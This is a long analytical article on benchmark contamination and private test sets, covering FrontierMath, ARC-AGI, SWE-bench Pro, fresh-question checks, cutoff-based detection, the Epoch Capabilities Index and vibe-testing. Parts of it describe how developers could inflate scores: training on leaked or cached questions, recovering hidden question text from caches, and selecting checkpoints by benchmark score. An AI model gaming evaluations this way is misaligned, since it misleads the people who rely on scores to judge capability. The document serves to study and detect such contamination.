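If a model's weights are downloadable, the owner of a test can run the model on their own computers and keep the questions there. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the tester has to send every question to those servers through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use the model. The servers also produce the model's answers. They don't receive the reference answers, but most of a strong model's answers will be right.

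What happens next depends on the company's rules and any contract with the tester. Under a zero data retention agreement, the company agrees not to store the questions and answers after the model replies. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, requires such an agreement from every provider whose models it tests, but acknowledges that some questions may still leak over time. A contract gives the company a strong reason to delete the questions, but the tester cannot check the company's servers to confirm that it has.

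A lab's data retention rules can prevent a private test from being run. In 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's retention terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that on 9 June the company began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. Staff can read them only through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags something harmful, and a log records each access.

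Anthropic partly reversed its data retention requirement in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company offered eligible customers zero retention while it prepared a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic also said it had never trained on business customers' data without permission. The default for organisations without an exemption is still 30 days' retention. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores for Fable 5 and 5.1 on the two older ARC-AGI tests but not on ARC-AGI-3, the newest. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three.

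Web access creates further risks. ARC Prize does not give models web search during its tests, because a search query could reveal a secret task. Models can also find leaked answers online. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 found leaked answers to 11 of the 1,266 problems, and Anthropic corrected its score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### FrontierMath: a private test with one lab inside

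FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

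Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's consent to mention it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score for its model o3.

In a statement in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, but outsiders cannot check. Even within its terms, someone who had read the problems could commission new ones on the same topics, or choose training data to match, without training a model on any FrontierMath problem.

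The same statement called the held-back set "unseen-by-OpenAI", which is too strong for 50 problems whose text OpenAI was due to receive. The set was also too small to reliably expose an inflated score. Suppose that, without any leak, a model would score about 80% on both the 50 problems and the other 250. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about ±12 points, so a leak that inflated the score on the 250 by 8 points could easily go unnoticed.

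Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a newer version of the benchmark, released on 12 June 2026, with 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

That access has not guaranteed OpenAI the lead. When the new version came out, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had no such access to the problems, though its servers would have received them during testing. This is good evidence that a lab can do well on FrontierMath without the solutions, but it doesn't show whether the solutions helped OpenAI's models.

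Epoch AI offers *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that were unsolved when it added them, on different terms. There are no solutions to leak, and a program checks any solution a model proposes. Epoch AI sells access to these programs and commits to offering it to everyone on equal terms. The disadvantage is that a problem drops out of the test once it is solved.

### ARC-AGI: two levels of secrecy

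In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a model sees a puzzle made of coloured grids and must produce the right output grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the model must work out by playing. ARC-AGI is unrelated to ARC, the set of school science questions.

ARC Prize groups its tasks by how widely they have been exposed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, which teach the format, along with 120 "semi-private" and 120 private evaluation tasks. Commercial models are tested on the semi-private tasks through their developers' APIs. Only a few trusted parties can access the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses for its own competition.

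The test's organiser protects the semi-private tasks mainly through the retention agreements and a new version of the test about once a year. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they improve a model, which limits what they can learn from scores. Its sponsors include AI labs, but it gives them no access to the secret tasks.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Labs can train on the public tasks, so exposure should raise those scores more. If semi-private scores catch up, the semi-private tasks may be leaking too. But the gap also closes when models get close to a perfect score. Several leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which limits the gap to at most 1.5 points.

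ARC Prize uses a similar comparison to help decide whether to accept a new score from an outside developer. On ARC-AGI-2, the public and semi-private scores must be within 3 points of each other. With 120 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so an honest entry could fail this check by chance.

#### From under 1% to 100% in months

Secrecy has not kept ARC-AGI-3 difficult. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The results list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later, GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November.

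Part of that rise comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, both on equally secret games. The model scores 62.7% in a basic harness, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Training for this kind of game may explain more of it. In an article about Opus 5, The Decoder considers specially prepared data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. But even 62.7% is far above the scores of a few months earlier, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation it devised. That looks more like skill at learning new games than recall of old ones,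 though the skill may be limited to games of this type.

### SWE-bench Pro: secret tasks and secret code

*SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper by the data company Scale AI, describes the company's benchmark of 1,865 coding tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 are commercial. Scale AI took the public and held-out tasks from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expects labs to leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble.

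That expectation matters for the held-out part because only the tasks are secret. The projects are on the internet, and the fixes that the tasks ask for probably are too. A model could have learned one of those fixes the way GPT-5.2 learned the name of a Django parameter. Keeping the tasks secret stops a lab from deliberately training on them, but an ordinary web crawl can still collect the answers.

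The commercial tasks are better protected because they come from 18 startups' private codebases, which a web crawl can't reach. But a closed model has to read some of that code to attempt a task, so testing reveals that part to the model's provider.

Scale AI publishes results for the commercial tasks on a separate leaderboard. A lower score there than on the public tasks could mean that the model had been exposed to the public tasks, or that the startups' code is harder to work with. Comparing public scores with held-out scores would be fairer, because both sets of tasks come from the same kind of project. But Scale Labs, the company's research arm, keeps the held-out results for internal use, so only Scale AI can make that comparison.

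| Secret part of the test | Tasks | Who has access beyond the owner | Public scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, private problems | 326 | OpenAI, for a subset | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 120 | Providers, while they run the tests | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | 120 | A few trusted parties | Competition only |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | 858 | No outside party named | No |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | 276 | The startups, for their own code | Yes |

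For every row, running a closed model would also send the questions to whoever operates it.

### Does secrecy keep a test useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that slow saturation and concluded that keeping test sets private does not. Their slides list private test sets among the myths about preventing saturation, with "no protective effect" once people know what kind of questions a test contains. How strongly this counts against private tests depends on how the study measured saturation and how many private tests it included.

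#### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the chance error. If s₁ and s₅ are those scores and n is the number of questions, the index S is

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

When the five models score the same, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, including 14 that reached 0.9.

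The formula divides by √n, whereas the usual standard error divides by n, so a 500-question test is treated as if it had about 22 questions. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.84, which means high saturation. With the usual standard error, the index would be 0.02, and the test would count as still able to separate the models.

The researchers chose this formula because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would otherwise make tiny gaps look large. When they used the usual error instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60.

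The index also doesn't measure whether the top scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling, which is half of the definition of saturation. It uses the best score so far in place of that ceiling, so five models that all scored 20% on a very hard test would get an index of 1.

#### Four private benchmarks

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference between those four and the 56 public ones, either in a direct comparison or after accounting for age, size and other features.

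With only four private benchmarks, the result is compatible with secrecy having a large benefit or none. Even the best possible result for secrecy, with all 29 saturated benchmarks public and none of the four private ones saturated, would happen by chance about 6% of the time if secrecy made no difference. That misses the usual 5% standard for significance. The researchers compared index values instead of counting saturated benchmarks, which uses more of the information, but four values still can't support a firm conclusion.

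Saturation does not measure contamination. If every leading model learned to solve a private test legitimately, the saturation index would rise to 1, and Akhtar and colleagues would count that as good news. ARC-AGI-3 may be partly an example of this.

Contamination can even lower the index. Suppose five models would all score 70% on a 500-question test, giving an index of 1. If one has trained on the questions and scores 85% instead, the index falls to about 0.2, and the benchmark seems to separate models better than before.

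In the study, larger benchmarks were less saturated and older ones somewhat more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. To make tests last longer, the study recommends making them large and refreshing them regularly, for example by rotating hidden sets of questions. To find out whether secrecy prevents contamination, researchers could publish a random half of a test's questions, as suggested earlier for audits, and compare scores on the two halves.

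### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Secrecy also hides a test's mistakes. In May 2026, 18 months after launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors in FrontierMath therefore did little to distort comparisons between models, but they made the models look less capable at mathematics than they were. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, so it was better placed to notice the errors than any independent mathematician.

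Public tests contain errors too, as OpenAI's audit of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks showed, but outsiders can find them. Nobody outside Scale AI can readily check the 1,134 tasks it keeps private. The owner of a private test could let independent experts examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. With an error rate of 42%, even a sample of 20 problems would contain about eight faulty ones, more than enough to reveal a serious problem.

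A secret test also requires readers to trust its owner instead of the lab. They have to assume that the owner marks answers correctly, treats all companies alike and doesn't let funders see the questions. ARC Prize tries to earn that trust by naming its donors, submitting its methods to a panel of three academics and promising to publish results within 30 days, whatever a sponsor wants. But the panel doesn't review individual results. ARC Prize's rules also cap the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, yet it lists the two GPT-6 Astra results on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000 and $19,000. It calculates costs from retail prices and may have paid less, which could explain the gap, but readers need ARC Prize to tell them whether it does.

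### Publishing questions that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test questions without their text, in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from in training.

The idea relies on a difference between training a language model and using it. When a model processes a question, it turns each token into lists of numbers called keys and values at every layer. It stores these in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the question each time it writes another token. To start answering, the model needs only the cache and one more list of numbers, from the second-to-last layer at the final token, whereas standard training needs the tokens themselves.

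The makers of a benchmark would therefore do the following:

1. They run each question through a widely used "anchor" model.
2. They publish the cache, the extra list of numbers and the reference answer, but not the question's text.
3. A tester converts the cache into a form that suits the model under test.
4. That model continues from the converted cache and writes its answer, which the tester marks as usual.

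The conversion is necessary because different models represent the same sentence with different numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest calculating the conversion from the two models' weights. They build on Cross-LoRA, a method for moving small trained add-ons from one model to another, and on evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. The files would be a manageable size, since they estimate on a poster about the proposal that MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes after compression. They add that tasks in which a model acts over many steps would need a different approach.

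This would be good at preventing accidents. A web crawler that collected the files would find numbers instead of questions, and nobody could paste the questions into a forum post. This would offer much less protection against a lab that wants to cheat.

The main difficulty is that a model with enough information to answer a question can often repeat it. Anyone with the anchor model could load the cache, tell the model to write out the problem and save the result as text. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss attacks that recover text from caches, and suggest adding noise or using newer model designs that make recovery harder. But a maths problem is useless if noise makes 17 indistinguishable from 19, and if the model can still distinguish them, it can probably write down the right number.

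A determined lab might not need the text. It could load the cache, keep it fixed and train the model to produce the published answer from it. Labs don't normally train this way, and the proposal promises protection only against standard methods.

Errors in the conversion would also distort scores. If the caches converted well for one model and badly for another, the first would score higher for reasons unrelated to its ability. To rule this out, testers would have to run both models on ordinary text as well and compare the results.

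The poster suggests withholding the anchor model's weights in stricter settings, which would make the text harder to recover. But testers need those weights to calculate the conversion, so someone they trust would have to do it for them. Outsiders also can't run the test on the leading closed models, because they have neither those models' weights nor a way to load a converted cache into them. The developers would have to run the test themselves or build a special service for it.

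## New questions as a check on old scores

Once a benchmark's questions are public, a tester can estimate how much exposure has raised scores by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, running the same models on both sets, and measuring the drop in score. The rebuilt ImageNet test used this method, but most of the drop there came from slightly harder images.

### Reading a drop

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 84% on a new one, each with 1,200 questions. The standard errors are about 0.9 and 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.4 points. The 6-point drop has a margin of error of ±2.7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

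Harder questions could explain the first model's 6-point drop on the new test. Suppose a second model finished training before the old test was published, so it can't have seen those questions. It scores 75% on the old test and 71% on the new one, which suggests that the new questions are harder. Subtracting its 4-point drop from the first model's 6 leaves only 2 points for exposure. The margin of error also grows to about ±4.4 points, because the calculation now includes chance error from four scores, so the true inflation could be zero or as much as 6 points.

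Subtracting points is a rough correction, since harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same number of points. If the new questions reduce the odds of a right answer by the same factor for both models, and the weaker model drops from 75% to 71%, the stronger one would drop from 90% to only 88%. That would leave 4 points of the stronger model's drop to attribute to exposure, instead of 2.

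And as with the student who had drilled past papers, a new test in the same format doesn't reveal benchmark-specific training.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the method to GSM8K. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

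The matching seems to have worked. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new ones may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K, like the unexposed model in the example above, did about equally well on both sets. But models that old solve few such problems, so their scores are a poor guide to how hard the questions are for strong models.

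Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, did about as well on both sets. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models' scores may have dropped so little on the new questions because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model. A leak would also raise a strong model's score only slightly, since the model would get few questions wrong without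 it. The small drops therefore show that these models' GSM8K scores were about right, but not that the models had never seen the questions.

Contamination didn't fully explain the larger drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

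These results are for models from the first half of 2024. The best of them already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so a similar comparison would reveal little about today's leading models.

### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

Unlike GSM1k, which was new only once, other benchmarks keep replacing or adding questions so that some are always newer than the models. *LiveBench* (2024) draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, which renews the whole test roughly every six months. Its makers also delay publishing the newest questions. By 2026 it covered 21 datasets in seven categories, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims.

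At that rate of replacement, a model's training data could still include about half of the questions even if it ends three months before the model is tested. Replacing questions also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, because a three-point rise could come from an easier batch.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids the first problem by dating every question. It contains 511 problems from programming contests held on three websites between May 2023 and May 2024. An evaluator can then limit a model's test to problems from after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. On problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, DeepSeek's coding model did much worse on those dated September 2023 or later, and it was released that month. GPT-4o did much worse on those dated November 2023 or later, just after its cutoff. Jain and colleagues concluded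 that both models had probably trained on the older problems.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does the same for software repair, using a program that automatically builds tasks like those in SWE-bench from resolved GitHub issues. The program produced 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 code changes, and 294 of those tasks formed the first benchmark. The researchers run every model five times themselves, in the same simple harness, and flag results on tasks that are older than the model. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each one solved.

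| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Every model tested on both benchmarks did worse on the new tasks, but that is weak evidence of exposure. A program selects the tasks in SWE-rebench, without the human checks used for SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of this problem. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 led the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the newest tasks. Its lead on the older benchmark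 may therefore have come partly from exposure.

The samples are too small to be sure that GPT-4.1's 4.4-point drop between January and March–April was not due to chance. The published standard errors of about 1 point make the drop look significant, but they cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second, so the choice of tasks adds a standard error of up to 6 points to the difference.

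Scores on fresh questions are generally imprecise because there are never many such questions. The February 2026 update had 57 tasks, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* lists the top six models at between 60.9% and 65.3%. With so few tasks, a score can have a standard error of more than 6 points, so the order of those six could easily be luck. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next update combined nearly three months into 110 tasks. Andriushchenko's *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (2026) puts the full collection at 860 tasks by June 2026, but the older ones are no longer new to recent models.

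### When a drop after the cutoff means contamination

Outsiders can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. An early example, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), found that among programming problems published before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. That link disappeared for problems published after the cutoff. Its disappearance is more convincing evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone, because harder new problems would lower the scores without removing the link.

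However, contamination doesn't always produce a drop. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models from four companies on them. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, though they should have scored lower if training on the older papers had helped them.

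The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. Three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the questions from after the cutoff. A similar test on an earlier collection of papers found drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points. Questions drawn from the same papers can therefore show a drop or not, depending on how closely they follow the papers' wording.

*Test of Time* also reports that after a model rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on the newer problems. Rewriting had less effect on questions about news events, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

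To see why, the researchers used 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 7B. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a model. A flat score across the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that the sources were absent from training. It may mean that reading them helped little with that form of question.

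Scores can also drop on newer questions without contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked five models to forecast events that were all decided after the models' training cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly worse on later events than on earlier ones. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date after its cutoff, so it is less help in forecasting later events.

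Their remedy is to look for a sudden change at the model's own cutoff and compare it with other models on the same questions:

J = (target − comparison, before the cutoff) − (target − comparison, after the cutoff)

Each bracket is a difference between two scores. If the later problems are harder for everyone, both models' scores fall by about the same amount and J stays near zero. It doesn't matter if the comparison model has seen the questions, as long as its exposure doesn't change at that date.

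On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, the jump J at each model's own cutoff was 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model showed a significant jump at any other date tested. This pattern is much better evidence of contamination than a simple before-and-after gap, and it supports the original interpretation of GPT-4o's drop. However, both models are from 2024, and the method needs many dated questions on each side of the cutoff.

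### Problems whose answers nobody had published

Another approach is to give models problems whose answers have not been published. Problems from a new competition qualify for a few hours, until contestants start posting solutions, though they may still resemble old ones.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations with definite answers. Some contributors took problems from their private notes. More often, contributors changed a problem from a recent paper enough that the old answer no longer helped. One such problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The researchers converted the answers to hard-to-guess numbers that a program could mark.

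With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without it, both solved 46. Astra seemed at first to have made several more mistakes, but the physicists rechecked their own solutions, found errors in them, and accepted Astra's answers. Two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, solved about half the problems or fewer, so the test was not easy for every current model.

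A model can't reach 49 out of 50 on such problems by reciting published answers, though it can use published methods. Chandra and colleagues infer from the results without web search that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. They can't entirely rule out leaks, because some contributors used AI tools while preparing their solutions, but leaks would have to cover most of the set to explain the result. The problems are now public, so later models' scores on them won't be such clean evidence.

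The result is less useful for ranking the top two models. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved with web search, plus three more. If the two were equally good, there would still be a one in four chance that the same model solved all three problems on which they differed. Each model also attempted the full set only once under each condition.

#### Open problems and computer-checked proofs

Open mathematical problems rule out leaked answers more completely, because nobody has an answer to leak. Chandra and colleagues cite two that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the famous Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In September, OpenAI released a proof that they can do so in finite time. The other is the "dying percolation conjecture". Its proof shows that random networks have no infinite connected cluster at the exact threshold where such clusters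 start to appear.

Both proofs also have formal versions, in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the company's marking, as they do with a private test, or worry that the reference answer is wrong. These results refute the strongest sceptical claim about AI models, that they can only repeat solutions from their training data.

Solutions to open problems don't show that any particular benchmark score is accurate. A model could prove a famous conjecture and still get 6 points of its SWE-bench Verified score from remembered code. A proof shows that a system succeeded at least once, whereas a score estimates how often a model succeeds on a defined set of tasks. To calculate a success rate on open problems, a reader would need to know how many the lab tried and failed to solve, how much computation it used and how much people helped.

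For similar reasons, open problems can't be used to rank models. Labs choose different problems and may use harnesses or models that customers can't buy. Once one model's solution is published, the problem is no longer a fair test for later models. *TheoPhysEval* gives every model the same questions, but it covers only one part of physics. The paper stresses that a physicist must also decide which questions are worth asking, and that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

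### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst can combine many benchmarks, rather than replace suspect ones, so that no single benchmark has much effect on the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores from 41 benchmarks to put models on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

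Averaging percentages wouldn't work, because models take different tests and some tests are harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead borrows a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they have few tests in common. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

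#### What happens to one leaked test

Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. On a benchmark with those values, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72%. If leaked answers raised its score to 82%, the capability estimated from this benchmark alone would be about 152.6.

Suppose that nine other benchmarks are equally informative and free of leaks, and each gives the model an estimate of 150. The combined estimate would be about 150.3, so the leak would have only a tenth of its original effect. With only four benchmarks, the minimum for inclusion, the estimate would be about 150.7. The real calculation estimates a separate slope and noise level for each benchmark instead of taking a simple average, but clean benchmarks still dilute the effect of a leak.

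Combining tests also reduces the chance error that makes small sets of fresh questions hard to use. It helps less with selective reporting, since a lab may publish only its better scores. Epoch AI therefore adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, whether they are good or bad.

#### What happens when every test has the same bias

Suppose instead that exposure raises the model's results on all ten benchmarks by an equivalent amount. Each benchmark would then put the model at 152.6, and so would the index. Adding more benchmarks would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The formula uses only scores, so it cannot distinguish a more capable model from one whose developer has trained it for every popular test.

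If all models benefited equally from exposure, the calculation would rate the benchmarks as easier, and comparisons between models would not change. The index, like a single benchmark, misleads when exposure is uneven between labs or between older and newer models. *General capability*, a forum post about measures of AI progress, makes the related objection that the index estimates a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability.

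Epoch AI accepts that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. It reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, open-weight models are further behind closed ones than the index suggests.

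## Why personal experience with a model is weak evidence

Someone who suspects that labs have trained for every popular benchmark may ignore the scores and just try the models. This common practice is called vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% said they had tested models this way, and 86% said they had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

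### What personal tests get right

People have good reasons to rely on their own experience with a model. They try it on the tasks they need done, so they don't have to ask whether the test resembles the job. Those tasks are usually more varied than a benchmark's questions. A request about last week's spreadsheet or a company's unpublished code is also very unlikely to be in a model's training data, and no lab will train a model to suit one user's habits.

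People also notice qualities that most benchmarks don't measure. In the survey, 92% of respondents said they judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the answer fitted into their work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of its employees, even though two of them were at the top of its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI could not have learned this from scores on that index.

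The best model may also depend on who is using it. Itzhak and colleagues took coding problems from two public benchmarks and rewrote them to suit four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Language models then judged the answers from each user's point of view. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o were compared for the beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 9% with the original prompts to 94% with the personalised ones. Its share was 8% when the prompts were rewritten without being personalised. The users and judges were simulated, so real beginners might choose differently, but a general ranking could still be wrong for a particular person.

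### What 20 prompts can show

Suppose someone tries a model on 20 prompts and it succeeds on 14, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such prompts could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

Comparing two models is harder still. If one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 75%, and each gets 20 separate prompts, the worse model will come out ahead about 30% of the time. The number of tasks per model needed to tell them apart reliably is roughly

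n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 70% and 75%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 tasks for each model.

Bigger differences take far fewer tasks to detect. Telling a 70% success rate from 80% takes about 290 tasks per model, 70% from 90% about 60, and 50% from 90% fewer than 20. A few days of use can therefore show that a new model is much better than an old one at some job, but not which of two leading models is slightly better, which is what people usually argue about.

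A heavy user who makes 30 requests a day will reach 1,250 in six weeks. But the calculation assumes independent tasks, and 30 requests about one project are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent ones. And hardly anyone records which requests succeeded.

### Biases that more use won't remove

More experience with a model reduces chance errors but not biases. One of the best-documented biases comes from people's beliefs about where an answer came from. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked on three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. A landing page told them which model they had, often falsely, so someone who believed they were using GPT-5 might have had GPT-3.5, or the reverse. The study concluded that people's ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

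Labels had a smaller effect in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), in which 500 people rated advice from humans and a language model. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for overall quality and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60, regardless of who wrote it. The true source mattered more, with the model's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46. People could therefore tell better advice from worse, but the label shifted their ratings about half as much as the real difference in quality did. A label naming a rival model might have a weaker effect than the label "AI".

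Expectations can also change how people rate their own work. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) told some participants that an AI system would study their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them, though no such system existed. Those participants rated their performance more highly than people who expected no help, but made about as many errors. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people still believed in a sham AI system after using it, even when the researchers had described it in negative terms.

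This placebo effect doesn't always appear. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people expected more from a computer input device said to have AI support, but after using it they didn't rate it as more usable or less demanding on standard questionnaires. Some still mentioned improvements in their comments.

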